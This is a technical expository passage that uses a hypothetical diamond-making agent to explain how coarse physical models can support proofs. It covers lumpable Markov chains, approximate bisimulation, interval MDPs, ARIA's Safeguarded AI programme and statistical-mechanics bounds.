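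Israeli and Goldenfeld's best-known example, rule 146, is only suspected of being irreducible, and the coarse law for rule 110 is useless. But *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* describes a simple way to build a better case, in which each cell has a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The whole system is irreducible, but the digits alone are easy to predict. A less contrived example is a universal automaton with 14 cell values, designed by Albert and Culik. Israeli and Goldenfeld filled the gaps in its table by having cells keep their current values, and found a coarse version with four values that never change, which tracks three kinds of lasting structure.

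So irreducibility at the level of atoms does not rule out a useful coarse law for carbon, but the law the agent needs may not exist. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted any projection that worked, whereas the diamond agent needs one that also determines whether its goal is met. The uncomputable phase diagrams described earlier show that even a single average over a whole material can be impossible to predict.

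Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that nearly all automata have some coarse law if the blocks are large enough. The table for a large block is enormous, but a short rule generates all of it, so it has a lot of structure that a projection can use. They didn't prove this, but supported it with experiments on thousands of random rules, including some experiments that excluded projections which only mark one impossible block. Small blocks can be very restrictive. *Renormalisation of Quantum Cellular Automata* (2024) studied exact coarse-graining for a row of qubits, the quantum version of bits, merging two cells and two time steps into one. Few cases worked, which the paper tentatively attributes to the limited choice of what to erase.

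### Lumping random processes

When the fine system is random, a coarse law has to predict probabilities. A *Markov chain* is a random process in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state. Merging states usually destroys this property, because past coarse states may help identify the current fine state.

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, use two definitions from Kemeny and Snell's textbook on Markov chains. A chain is *strongly lumpable* if its coarse version is a Markov chain with the same transition probabilities for every initial distribution, meaning every way of assigning probabilities to the starting states. It is *weakly lumpable* if the coarse version is a Markov chain for at least one initial distribution. Strong lumpability requires that, for any two blocks *B* and *C*,

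the total probability of moving from *x* into *C* is the same for every *x* in *B*.

Consider a grain of carbon with three possible states and some invented probabilities:

| From | To perfect diamond | To flawed diamond | To graphite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect diamond | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Flawed diamond | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Graphite | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If we merge the two kinds of diamond into one state, the chain is strongly lumpable, because both kinds turn into graphite with probability 0.1. An agent can therefore predict the coarse state without knowing whether the diamond is flawed.

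If the middle row is changed to 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, flawed diamond becomes three times as likely as perfect diamond to turn into graphite, and the chain is no longer strongly lumpable. A grain that has just turned from graphite into diamond must be flawed, so its risk of turning back at the next step is 30%. If it stays diamond, it may have become perfect, and its risk falls to about 21%. The coarse state is "diamond" both times, so that state alone doesn't determine the probability of turning into graphite.

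Weak lumpability can make a coarse law look more dependable than it is. Rosas and colleagues give a four-state example in which states 1 and 2 form block A and states 3 and 4 form block B. From states 1 and 3, the system moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability. From states 2 and 4, it moves to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If all four states are equally likely at the start, the sequence of blocks looks exactly like fair coin tosses. But if the system starts in state 1, the next block is certain to be A.

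An agent that relies on a weakly lumpable law therefore needs its trusted model to include a premise about the initial distribution. The agent's actions could make that premise false, for instance if the way it prepares the carbon favours some microstates over others in the same block. Strong lumpability avoids this problem because it depends only on the transition probabilities.

### Three kinds of closure

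Rosas and colleagues compare three ways in which a coarse process can be self-contained:

- It has *informational closure* if someone who knows its whole coarse past could not predict its future any better by also knowing the microstates.
- *Causal closure* compares two ways of sorting the past. One groups together all the fine histories that give the same predictions about the coarse future, and the other does the same with coarse histories. The process is causally closed if the two sets of groups match one to one.
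- *Computational closure* concerns the groups of fine histories that give the same predictions about the *fine* future. The process is computationally closed if merging some of these groups yields the groups that coarse histories form when sorted by their predictions about the coarse future.

They proved that informational and causal closure are equivalent. If the coarse state depends only on the present microstate, as it does under *f*, both also imply computational closure. Computational closure does not imply the other two, as the four-state chain shows. When its coarse sequence looks like coin tosses, every coarse history gives the same prediction, so all coarse histories form a single group, which can be produced by merging all the fine groups. The process is therefore computationally closed, but it is not informationally closed, because knowing the microstate would still reveal the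 next block with certainty.

Informational closure allows the coarse process to have a memory. Rosas and colleagues describe a system that cycles through *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with *a* and *b* merged into A and *c* and *d* merged into B. The coarse sequence is A, A, B, B and so on. The chain is not strongly lumpable, because the present value alone doesn't determine the next one, but an agent that also remembers the previous value can predict the sequence perfectly. If a coarse description of carbon seems to lack a law, adding a record of recent coarse values may supply one.

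*Emergence* (2025), a review of the field, explains causal closure as the ability to control a system at the large scale without knowing anything about the lower level. But Rosas and colleagues note that their definition guarantees such control only if the model includes the whole system or its probabilities stay the same when someone intervenes. A law learned by watching undisturbed carbon might fail once the agent heats it, so the agent needs a closed law for each action it might take.

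*Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025) objects that closure doesn't show that the large scale contributes anything, and gives an example of a coarse description that is fully consistent with the fine one but has no causal role of its own. The objection is reasonable against closure as a theory of emergence, but it matters little to an agent that only wants correct predictions. A bigger concern for the agent is that a closed process can be useless for prediction. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is informationally closed, since nothing in the past helps to predict it.

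### Molecules in two chambers

One of their case studies is the Ehrenfest model, a simplified gas of *n* molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks a molecule at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability *q*. The microstate records which chamber each molecule is in, and the coarse state is *z*, the number in the left chamber. At the next step,

- *z* falls by one with probability *qz*/*n*,
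- *z* rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*, and
- *z* stays the same with probability 1 − *q*.

These probabilities depend only on *z*, so the chain is strongly lumpable and has all three kinds of closure. With 40 molecules, 41 coarse states replace about a trillion microstates with no loss in predicting *z*. Setting *z* also gives as much control over its future as setting the position of every molecule would. The goal "at least ten molecules are on the left" can still be stated in terms of *z*, but "molecule 7 is on the left" cannot.

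The law holds because the molecules are interchangeable. If one were stuck in place, the probability that *z* falls would depend on which chamber that molecule was in. Rosas (2025) proved a general version in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*. Suppose a set of symmetries, such as swaps of identical molecules, leaves all the transition probabilities of a Markov chain unchanged. If each block consists of the microstates that these symmetries turn into one another, the coarse process is informationally closed. Smaller sets of symmetries give finer descriptions that are also closed.

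Rosas tested this on Hopfield networks, simple neural networks that store patterns and retrieve them from partial versions. The networks had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Coarse descriptions based on the symmetries, such as one that ignores a letter's orientation, predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random coarse descriptions of the same size. Random descriptions are a weak baseline, but the result is consistent with the theorem.

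Symmetry helps less with carbon. Swapping two identical carbon atoms changes nothing that matters, so the agent can ignore which atom is which, but it still has to know where the atoms are. Density discards far more information than which atom is which. The block of graphite and metal with a density of 3.50 would respond to heat differently from diamond, so density can't obey an exact law of its own unless other premises exclude such cases. Even then, its dynamics may be only nearly closed.

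## Abstractions with a bounded error

A coarse law that is slightly wrong can still support a proof, as long as the agent knows how wrong it can be. A calculation of how a steel bar cools is never exactly right, but an engineer can use it to work out when the bar will be safe to touch.

### Why exact matching fails

Suppose a hot diamond sits in an ice bath at 0 °C and its temperature halves every minute. The agent records the temperature to the nearest degree. Diamonds at 501.4 °C and 500.6 °C both round to 501, but a minute later they are at 250.7 °C and 250.3 °C, which round to 251 and 250. No exact law can therefore predict the next rounded temperature from the current one alone, because of a difference too small to matter.

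Keeping every decimal place would require infinitely many coarse states, and the law would still need exactly the right cooling rate. If the real diamond loses heat 0.1% faster than the model predicts, exact bisimulation fails again. *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems* (Girard and Pappas, 2007) calls exact relations "restrictive and not robust" for systems that interact with the physical world. *Approximation Metrics based on Probabilistic Bisimulations for General State-Space Markov Processes* (Abate, 2011) makes the same criticism for random processes, where a small change in a model's parameters can destroy an exact match.

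### Matching within a distance

Girard and Pappas's alternative starts from an *observation* of each state, which here is the temperature, and a way to measure the distance between observations. A relation between real states *x* and coarse states *y* is a *δ-approximate bisimulation* if, whenever *x* and *y* are related:

1. their observations differ by at most δ,
2. for every step *x* → *x*′, some step *y* → *y*′ with the same action leads to a related pair *x*′ and *y*′, and
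3. for every step *y* → *y*′, some step *x* → *x*′ with the same action does so too.

Every starting state of each system must also have a related starting state in the other. If δ is 0, this is ordinary bisimulation. The first two conditions alone define approximate simulation.

For the diamond in the ice bath, let the coarse law be "halve the temperature and round to the nearest degree", and relate *x* to *y* if they differ by at most one degree. After a minute, halving reduces the difference to at most half a degree, and rounding adds at most half a degree more. The new pair is therefore also related, so the coarse prediction stays within one degree however long the diamond cools.

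Exact matches can be chained without loss, but each approximate match in a chain loosens the error bound. If one model is within δ₁ of the real system and a simpler model is within δ₂ of the first, we know only that the simpler model is within δ₁ + δ₂ of the real system.

### Shrinking the goal

An agent that uses an approximate model has to aim for a smaller target. Let *Q* be a sound coarse predicate, and let *Q*_δ be true of a coarse value only if *Q* is true of every value within δ of it. The agent proves that *Q*_δ holds at time *t* in every coarse run. Then:

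1. By approximate simulation, each real run has a matching coarse run that stays within δ of it.
2. The matching run satisfies *Q*_δ at time *t*, because every coarse run does.
3. The real coarse value is within δ of a value that satisfies *Q*_δ, so it satisfies *Q*.
4. *Q* is sound, so the microstate satisfies *P*.

Girard and Pappas state that if the unsafe region lies farther than δ from everything the coarse system can reach, the real system is safe. They also point out that the smallest δ for which this works is impossible to compute exactly for most infinite systems. An overestimate is still sound and usually easier to find.

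Suppose the condition is that the density is at least 3.50 grams per cubic centimetre. If the model predicts density to within 0.005, the agent has to prove that the predicted density is at least 3.505. If the agent then replaces the model with a simpler one that can differ from it by 0.004, the requirement rises to 3.509. Perfect diamond has a density of 3.515, so if the total error were above 0.015, the required prediction would be higher than diamond's density and the agent would have to reject every plan for making diamond.

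### Systems that converge and systems that don't

The ice bath is an easy case because cooling brings different temperatures together. Pola and Tabuada (2007), in *Symbolic Models for Nonlinear Control Systems*, study a general version of this property, called *incremental stability*. If two runs of such a system start from different states but receive the same inputs, the distance between them stays below a limit that shrinks to zero over time. Earlier work showed that these systems have coarse models whose precision the designer can choose in advance. Pola and Tabuada extended this result to systems with outside disturbances. Ordinary approximate bisimulation treats the controller's choices and the disturbances alike, so they combined it with the alternating relations described earlier, which require a plan to work whatever the disturbance.

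Suppose instead that each step doubled differences, as chaotic motion does. With further rounding at each step, an initial error of 0.5 could grow to 1.5, 3.5 and 7.5 in the next three steps, and to more than 1,000 after ten. A coarse model with fine enough resolution can still be accurate for a short time, but by the earlier estimate, errors in the positions of carbon atoms double about 30 million times a second even at room temperature.

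No finite coarse model can be approximately bisimilar to such a system with a small δ over an unlimited time. A finite model has to relate many real states to the same coarse state *y*. If the system is deterministic, each of those real states has only one possible future, and by the third condition that future must stay within δ of any coarse run from *y*. The futures of two such states must therefore stay within 2δ of each other forever, but in a chaotic system they eventually move further apart than that.

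One-sided approximate simulation is still possible, because the coarse model can include every cell where the real state might go. But the list of possible cells gets longer with each step, until the model predicts almost nothing.

The agent doesn't need to predict the positions of atoms, however. In a furnace at a steady temperature, the average temperatures of two diamonds can converge even while their atoms move chaotically. Graphite on the verge of turning into diamond is a harder case. Two boxes of it with almost the same density and temperature could end up containing different materials if a crystal starts to grow in only one of them. The coarse quantities then diverge too, just when the agent needs to predict them.

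### A distance between decisions

Many processes are too random for the agent to predict a single coarse value within δ, but it may still be able to limit the error in an average. A *Markov decision process* is a Markov chain in which an agent chooses an action at each step and receives a numerical reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes each step's reward count γ times as much as the previous step's. (This γ is unrelated to the concretization function.) The *value* of a state is the expected total discounted reward from that state if the agent acts as well as possible.

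A *bisimulation metric* measures how much the difference between two states matters for such decisions. For states *s* and *s*′, a common version is

*D*(*s*, *s*′) = the largest value, over all actions, of [difference in reward + γ × *W*]

Here *W* is the smallest total needed to turn one state's next-step probabilities into the other's, where moving an amount of probability from state *u* to state *v* adds that amount times *D*(*u*, *v*). Because *D* appears on both sides of the equation, one can start with all distances at zero and recalculate them until they settle. States at distance zero are exactly bisimilar.

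For example, let γ be 0.99, and give the agent a reward of 0.01 for every step in which the box holds diamond. If the box holds diamond forever, its value is 1, and if it holds graphite forever, its value is 0. The distance between these two states satisfies *D* = 0.01 + 0.99*D*, so it is also 1. Now take two seed crystals that give no reward at first. At the next step, seed A becomes permanent diamond with probability 0.90 and seed B with probability 0.88, and otherwise they become permanent graphite. To match the probabilities, we have to move 0.02 of probability across a distance of 1, so

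*D*(A, B) = 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0198

The values of the seeds are 0.891 and 0.8712, which differ by the same amount.

Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses distances of this kind to limit the error from planning with a coarse description:

value error ≤ (learning error + abstraction error) / (1 − γ)

The *learning error* is the largest change in the coarse values when the agent recalculates them by looking one step ahead, and it falls to zero once the agent has solved the coarse problem. In the simplest case, where one original state represents each block, the *abstraction error* is the largest distance between a state and its representative. Rosas's theorem allows any distance that is at least as large as the difference one step of looking ahead can make. The division by 1 − γ appears because the agent might make the same error *e* at every step, and

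*e* + γ*e* + γ²*e* + … = *e* / (1 − γ)

Suppose γ is 0.99, the learning error is 0 and the abstraction error is 0.01. The limit on the value error is then 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. If all values lie between 0 and 1, this limit is useless, since any guess in that range is within 1 of the truth. To guarantee an error of at most 0.05, the agent would need an abstraction error of at most 0.0005.

The real error can be far smaller than the limit. If we merge the two seeds and let A represent both, the limit is 0.0198 / 0.01 = 1.98, but the coarse value of B is wrong by only 0.0198. The seeds differ in a single step, while the formula allows for the same mistake at every step. An agent that acts only on proof can't assume the error is this small, so to prove that one state is better than another, it needs their coarse values to differ by at least twice the limit.

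Rosas proposes that a learning agent should start with a coarse description and refine it once the learning error falls to about the size of the abstraction error. On small test problems, this gave nearly optimal results with much less information about states and actions. For the diamond agent, more computing time can remove the first part of the error in the formula, but only a better description can reduce the second. Calculating the second part for real carbon would require knowing how the microstates in each block behave.

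### Interval Markov decision processes

Another approach is to put the uncertainty into the transition probabilities. An *interval Markov decision process* gives a lowest and a highest possible probability for each step, and the agent plans for the worst combination:

1. **Divide the coarse quantities into cells.** As *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) describes, each region of the continuous space becomes one state of the finite model.
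2. **Bound the probabilities.** For each action and each pair of cells, find limits on the probability of moving from the first cell to the second. The limits must hold for every starting point in the first cell.
3. **Calculate the worst case.** Work backwards from the goal. At each step, the agent picks the action with the best guarantee, on the assumption that nature picks the least favourable probabilities that lie in the intervals and add up to 1.

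Suppose that the carbon is in one of three cells, "diamond", "mixed" and "ruined". It stays in the first or the last forever once it gets there. From "mixed", the agent can press the carbon hard or gently for an hour, with these invented probabilities:

| Action | To diamond | Still mixed | To ruined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press hard | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Press gently | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.78 to 0.88 | 0 to 0.02 |

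To find the worst case for pressing hard, start with the lowest number in each interval. These add up to 0.75, which leaves 0.25 to distribute. Give as much as possible to "ruined", which raises it to 0.15, and the rest to "mixed", which rises to 0.55. "Diamond" stays at 0.30. If *w* is the guaranteed probability of eventually reaching diamond by pressing hard every hour, then

*w* = 0.30 + 0.55*w*

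*w* = 0.30 / 0.45 ≈ 0.67

The most favourable probabilities give 0.91, so the true figure lies between the two. The worst-case probabilities for pressing gently are 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02, which guarantee at least 0.10 / 0.12 ≈ 0.83.

If the builders require a guaranteed probability of success of at least 80%, the agent can't press hard every hour, even though doing so might actually succeed 90% of the time. Pressing gently every hour meets the requirement after 26 hours. The calculation also gives a quicker plan, in which the agent presses gently for up to 15 hours and then, if the carbon is still mixed, presses hard for up to five more. This plan guarantees an 80% probability of success within 20 hours.

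Wider intervals are sound as long as they contain the true probabilities, but they can make the guarantee useless. Suppose a cruder analysis of pressing hard gives 0 to 0.50 for "diamond" and 0.40 to 0.90 for "still mixed". In the worst case, the carbon never becomes diamond, so the guarantee for this action falls from 67% to zero. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) reports a similar effect. One of its methods assumes a limit on how quickly the next state can change as the present state changes, and uses that limit to enclose every possible next state. The enclosure can be wide enough to include transitions that never appeared in the sampled data, and the lower ends of some intervals drop to zero.

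The same paper builds intervals from sampled data. These intervals are guaranteed to be correct with high probability, but they could be wrong if the samples were unrepresentative. A proof that assumes they are correct leaves out this risk, so the builders have to add it to the probability of failure.

### The number of cells

Smaller cells generally give narrower intervals, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of quantities. Dividing each of *n* quantities into *k* parts gives *k*ⁿ cells. With a hundred parts each for density, temperature and pressure, there are a million cells and a trillion pairs of cells for each action. Adding three more quantities, such as metal content, hydrogen content and grain size, gives a trillion cells and 10²⁴ pairs. Halving the cell width for all six quantities would multiply the number of cells by 64.

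*Beyond Interval MDPs* notes that this *state explosion* limits accuracy as well as speed. The problem gets much worse if the solid isn't uniform. An agent that tracked only the temperatures of a thousand pieces of the diamond, with each temperature range divided into a hundred intervals, would need 10²⁰⁰⁰ cells.

*Compositional Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis for Continuous-Time Systems* (Mallik, Schmuck and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem by building a separate coarse model for each component. It applies this method to a system of 200 components with 400 variables in all. If each component has two variables and each variable's range is divided into ten intervals, one model of the whole system would need 10⁴⁰⁰ cells, but the separate models need 20,000 in total.

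Each component's controller has to treat its neighbours as disturbances and handle anything they might do. This works well only if the components affect one another weakly. Adjacent pieces of hot diamond exchange heat quickly, so a worst-case analysis of one piece could be very pessimistic.

Most guarantees of this kind apply only at the sampling times, and the error can grow in between. For example, a proof about the temperature at the start of every minute wouldn't rule out a spike halfway through the minute that turned some of the diamond into graphite. Mallik and colleagues therefore also limit how much the error can grow between samples.

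### Sound but too loose

David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, discussed this difficulty with a commenter under the 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems*. (The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* sorts research agendas by the problems on this list.) The post proposes proofs that cover every situation an AI system might face, since tests can cover only some. Nobody could know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, but davidad argues that a proof could still put an upper limit on the probability.

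The commenter doubts that checking every combination of states and actions is feasible even in principle, because a realistic model has far too many. A checker could stop when it runs out of compute, but then it would miss some combinations. It could instead coarse-grain the model enough to check it with the available compute, but then the result would depend on how good the coarse-graining is.

Davidad agrees that coarse-graining is essential and that more computing time gives tighter bounds, but replies that a finite calculation can give sound bounds on a model with uncountably many states, citing interval Markov decision processes as an example. If the bounds are too loose to justify confidence in a proposed policy, the system can't use that policy. Davidad calls this failure "a flop rather than a foom", meaning a disappointment instead of a catastrophe.

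The example of the three cells of carbon supports davidad on this point. Widening the intervals made the agent reject a plan, not accept a bad one. But the bounds are guaranteed only if the model is correct, so the commenter's worry about quality still applies if the model is missing a transition or has an interval that is too narrow.

The two agree about much of the rest. Davidad doesn't expect existing model-checking methods to scale well, and wants AI to help search for proofs that combine several kinds of argument instead of relying on a single coarse-graining. That would require a framework for building world models from smaller components, which davidad considers the hard part of the plan.

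### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme on these ideas at ARIA, a British research funding agency. Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme originally aimed to build support for a "gatekeeper" through which powerful AI systems would have to act, with mathematical guarantees of safety. Such a gatekeeper is close to the proof-based agent on a much larger scale.

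The programme has changed a lot since then. It cancelled a planned phase of machine-learning research because, as Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general AI models had improved so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, who has since become director, writes that £18 million moved from that work to tools for modelling and proof. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before.

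Researchers are still looking for a common mathematical language for modelling systems that mix continuous and discrete, random and deterministic parts. It should not assume that a system has finitely many states, and it should be able to represent uncertainty that can't be expressed as a single probability. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams' ultimate goal is to use this language to model many kinds of system formally and over-approximate them soundly. The diamond agent needs to do the same for carbon. Some of the theory projects have closed and others are still active.

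The applications have moved away from physics for now. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes eight projects, with £22 million in total funding, that test whether AI can help prove that real software and hardware are secure. ARIA dropped a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical applications, in which software controls physical processes, but let existing projects finish. Software is easier to start with because its complete rules are already written down.

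### What AI-written proofs make easier

Finding a formal proof used to take a huge amount of work. According to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), verifying the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years. AI agents have changed this. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that many Claude Code agents, working in parallel on a small operating system, produced 1.6 million lines for the proof checker Rocq. Nobody has to trust most of those lines, because Rocq checks them.

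Large projects remain harder than single theorems. In *Vero* (2026), which tests agents on whole collections of code, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but often left a collection unfinished. The collections it completed typically had a library of intermediate results that many proofs could use. A proof about carbon could also reuse arguments across similar cells.

The main difficulty is now deciding what to prove. *SWE-Proof* (2026) tested whether formal specifications help agents fix real software problems. An agent solved 85.0% of the problems without a specification. It did no better when it wrote its own specification and proved its code against it, but with a correct specification it solved between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the proof system. Less than half of the gain came from learning which functions to change. *Pre-QED* (2026), which builds on machine-checked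 proofs for 123 software libraries, also concludes that what to prove has replaced how to prove it as the main difficulty. A library can be labeled "verified" even when its theorem covers only one sequence of calls.

*Specula* (2026) is more directly relevant to carbon because it concerns coarse models of complicated software. It finds that AI agents have no reliable way to choose the right level of abstraction without expert guidance. Their models often omit important behaviours and include states the real system never reaches. For the diamond agent, the omissions would be the danger, like the missing air leak in the earlier heating example.

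Given a sound model of carbon, AI systems could probably help a great deal in tightening loose bounds. They could prove narrower intervals for many more cells than a human team could, and look for arguments that avoid dividing the whole space into cells.

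## From every microstate to almost every microstate

However tight the agent's bounds become, a block still contains its worst microstates. A jumble of carbon atoms can have the same density as diamond, and so far the agent has excluded such jumbles only by assuming that the solid contains none. Physicists in statistical mechanics, which explains the behaviour of bulk matter from its atoms, leave the jumbles in the block and argue that they are too rare to matter. An agent can reason the same way, but it then proves a weaker result, about almost every microstate instead of every one, and needs new premises about probability.

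### The weaker guarantee

A sound *Q* requires every microstate in the block to satisfy *P*. For the weaker version, we choose a *measure* μ on each block, which gives a probability to every set of microstates in it, and a small number η. The agent then has to prove that

μ(microstates in the block of *y* where *P* is false) ≤ η, for every *y* where *Q*(*y*) is true.

*P* is then *typical* of these blocks.

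The result depends heavily on the choice of μ. The four atoms have ten microstates with a total of 14, and four of these satisfy *P*. If all ten are equally likely, *P* has a probability of 40%. But if the two missing bonds always belong to the same atom, only microstates like (4, 4, 4, 2) can occur, and *P* is certain.

The trusted model therefore needs a premise that links μ to the way the carbon was made. The real distribution doesn't have to match μ closely. If the real process makes no set of microstates more than *K* times as likely as μ does, the probability of failure is at most *K*η, which is still tiny if η is small enough.

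The agent also has to consider its action. If *F*(*x*) is the microstate that follows *x*, it must prove that

μ(microstates in the block of *y* where *P*(*F*(*x*)) is false) ≤ η.

The exceptions here may be different microstates from the ones that fail *P* now, since an intact diamond can be about to fall apart.

### How rare the exceptions can be

Suppose that each of *N* atoms is short of a neighbour with probability *p*, independently of the others, and let *r* be the fraction that are short. A standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far *r* is likely to rise above *p*:

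probability that *r* ≥ *p* + *h* ≤ exp(−2*Nh*²)

To prove the inequality, let *d* be 1 if an atom is short and 0 if it isn't. For any positive λ, the average of exp(λ(*d* − *p*)) is at most exp(λ²/8). Because the atoms are independent, we can multiply these averages, so the average of exp(λ*N*(*r* − *p*)) is at most exp(*N*λ²/8). A positive quantity with average *A* reaches a value *B* with probability at most *A*/*B*, so the probability that *r* − *p* is at least *h* is at most exp(*N*λ²/8 − λ*Nh*). Setting λ = 4*h* gives the inequality.

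For a cubic centimetre of diamond and a departure of one in a million, the exponent is

2 × (1.76 × 10²³) × (10⁻⁶)² ≈ 3.5 × 10¹¹

and the same bound applies to a departure below *p*. Written out as a decimal, exp(−3.5 × 10¹¹) has some 150 billion zeros after the point. The size of the sample does all the work here. With only a million atoms, the bound on a departure of one in a thousand is exp(−2), or about 14%.

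If *p* is 0.5%, the box fails the 99% threshold only if *r* exceeds *p* by half a percentage point, which has a probability of at most exp(−8.8 × 10¹⁸). But if *p* is 1.1%, the same inequality makes failure practically certain. The agent has to get *p* from measurements or from a model of how the crystal grew.

### Atoms that fail together

The atoms in a crystal are not independent, since one nitrogen atom can leave four carbon atoms short. But if the nitrogen atoms land in their places independently, the bound weakens only mildly. Changing what occupies one place changes the number of short atoms by at most four, and a more general inequality, McDiarmid's, then divides the exponent by 4². The exponent falls from 3.5 × 10¹¹ to 2.2 × 10¹⁰, which is still very large.

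If atoms go wrong in groups of *m*, there are only *N*/*m* independent events, so the exponent shrinks by a factor of *m*. Clumps of 3.5 × 10¹¹ atoms, which would be just over a micrometre across, reduce the exponent for a one-in-a-million departure to 1, so the bound no longer rules out departures of that size. A departure of half a percentage point, which would break the threshold, still has a probability of at most exp(−2.5 × 10⁷).

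A cause that affects the whole box is much worse, because adding more atoms does not average it out. Suppose that one furnace in a hundred has a faulty thermometer and leaves 5% of the atoms short. The agent's probability of failure is then about 1%, and would be the same for a box ten times the size.

A change of phase can behave like this even when no equipment is faulty. Suppose the carbon has an even chance of starting to crystallize as diamond, and that once it starts, the whole box converts. On average half the atoms end up in diamond, but any given box converts either completely or not at all. A proof that treated the atoms as independent would wrongly imply that each box is almost certain to end up about half diamond.

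### An equilibrium measure predicts graphite

Temperature and pressure were useless as a coarse state when the proof had to cover every microstate, because the inner approximation was empty. They become informative once the agent adopts the usual measure of statistical mechanics, the *equilibrium measure*, which gives each microstate a weight of

exp(−(*E* + *pV*)/*kT*)

where *E* is the energy, *p* the pressure, *V* the volume, *T* the temperature and *k* Boltzmann's constant. At most temperatures and pressures, nearly all the probability then belongs to a single phase.

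At room temperature and pressure, that phase is graphite. Diamond's free energy, which takes account of both its energy and its number of microstates, is about 2.9 kilojoules per mole higher, or 1.17 *kT* per atom. For the whole box, the equilibrium measure makes diamond less likely than graphite by a factor of

exp(1.17 × 1.76 × 10²³) ≈ exp(2 × 10²³).

This calculation is correct for carbon that has had unlimited time to settle down, and in such carbon a diamond ring is far less likely than any of the departures in the last two sections. Diamond rings are nevertheless common, because the calculation doesn't describe carbon that somebody recently made into diamond. That process makes diamond microstates more likely by the same factor of exp(2 × 10²³). This factor is the *K* of the weaker guarantee, and no η that the agent has proved is small enough to offset it.

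An agent that makes this mistake at room pressure only rejects good plans, since it expects every diamond to be graphite. The mistake is dangerous at high pressure. Diamond is the equilibrium form at 50,000 atmospheres and room temperature, so the agent could prove that squeezing cold graphite will make diamond. But the graphite stays graphite because its atoms almost never have enough energy to rearrange, so manufacturers need heat and molten metal as well as pressure.

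### How long a diamond lasts

Diamond at room pressure is *metastable*, meaning that it takes a very long time to turn into the equilibrium form. To describe it, physicists restrict the equilibrium measure μ to a region *D* of microstates, here those in which the carbon is diamond. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 gives a new measure, μ_D.

If the starting microstate follows μ_D, then after *n* steps

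probability that *P* is false ≤ μ_D(*P* is false) + *n* × μ_D(the next step leaves *D*).

This follows because the motion of the atoms leaves μ unchanged. For any set *S* of microstates in *D*, the probability under μ of being in *S* is therefore the same at every step. Also requiring the carbon to have started in *D* can't raise that probability, and rescaling divides it by μ(*D*), so the probability of being in *S* at any step is at most μ_D(*S*). The first term comes from taking *S* to be the microstates in *D* that fail *P*. The second comes from taking *S* to be the microstates about to leave *D* and adding the bound over the *n* steps.

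The second term depends on the energy barrier between diamond and graphite. A common estimate of how often atoms get over a barrier *B* is

rate = (attempts per second) × exp(−*B*/*kT*).

For illustration, suppose that the change starts at the surface and that *B* is 7 electronvolts, slightly less than the energy that binds a carbon atom into diamond. With 4 × 10¹³ attempts per second, the frequency of diamond's fastest vibrations, the average waiting times are:

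| Temperature | One surface atom | First of 10¹⁶ surface atoms |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 10¹⁰⁴ seconds | 10⁸⁸ seconds |
| 1000 K | 150 trillion years | 5 days |
| 2000 K | 3 hours | a trillionth of a second |

The universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old, so at room temperature the agent can ignore this risk. At 1000 K the first atom moves within a week, but the goal allows some 10²¹ failures, so that first move matters only if each rearrangement makes the next one easier. At 2000 K the diamond lasts less than a day.

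These lifetimes are accurate only if the barrier *B* in the trusted model is accurate. Lowering *B* by one electronvolt shortens the waits at 1000 K by a factor of about 110,000, and contact with certain metals can lower it. The estimate also omits burning, which destroys a hot diamond in air much sooner.

Even μ_D can be the wrong measure. If removing an atom from the crystal takes 6 electronvolts, μ_D gives a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸ that a room-temperature diamond has even one empty place. Real diamonds have many, left over from growth or radiation, because at room temperature the empty places can't move to the surface and disappear. An agent that used μ_D to calculate *p* would badly underestimate *p*. The agent has to treat these defects as part of the diamond's history and measure them.

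### From colliding spheres to fluid equations

The metastable argument only has to show that the carbon stays in one phase. It is much harder to prove that coarse quantities follow a particular law for almost every starting microstate. In the best-known success, *Hilbert's sixth problem* (Deng, Hani and Ma, 2025) derives the equations of fluid flow from a gas of colliding hard spheres. The result addresses the mathematician David Hilbert's 1900 request for a derivation of the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms.

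Their gas consists of about *N* spheres of diameter ε in a box with sides of length 1. (A sphere that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite side, so there are no walls.) The starting positions and velocities are random and almost independent, except that spheres can't overlap. In three dimensions, the number

α = *N*ε²

measures how often a sphere collides. The derivation takes two limits:

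1. In the *kinetic limit*, the number of spheres grows to infinity and their diameter shrinks to zero while α stays fixed. The gas then follows the *Boltzmann equation*, which describes how many spheres there are at each position and velocity.
2. In the *hydrodynamic limit*, α grows to infinity. Collisions become so frequent that density, average velocity and temperature are enough to describe the gas at each point, and they follow the fluid equations.

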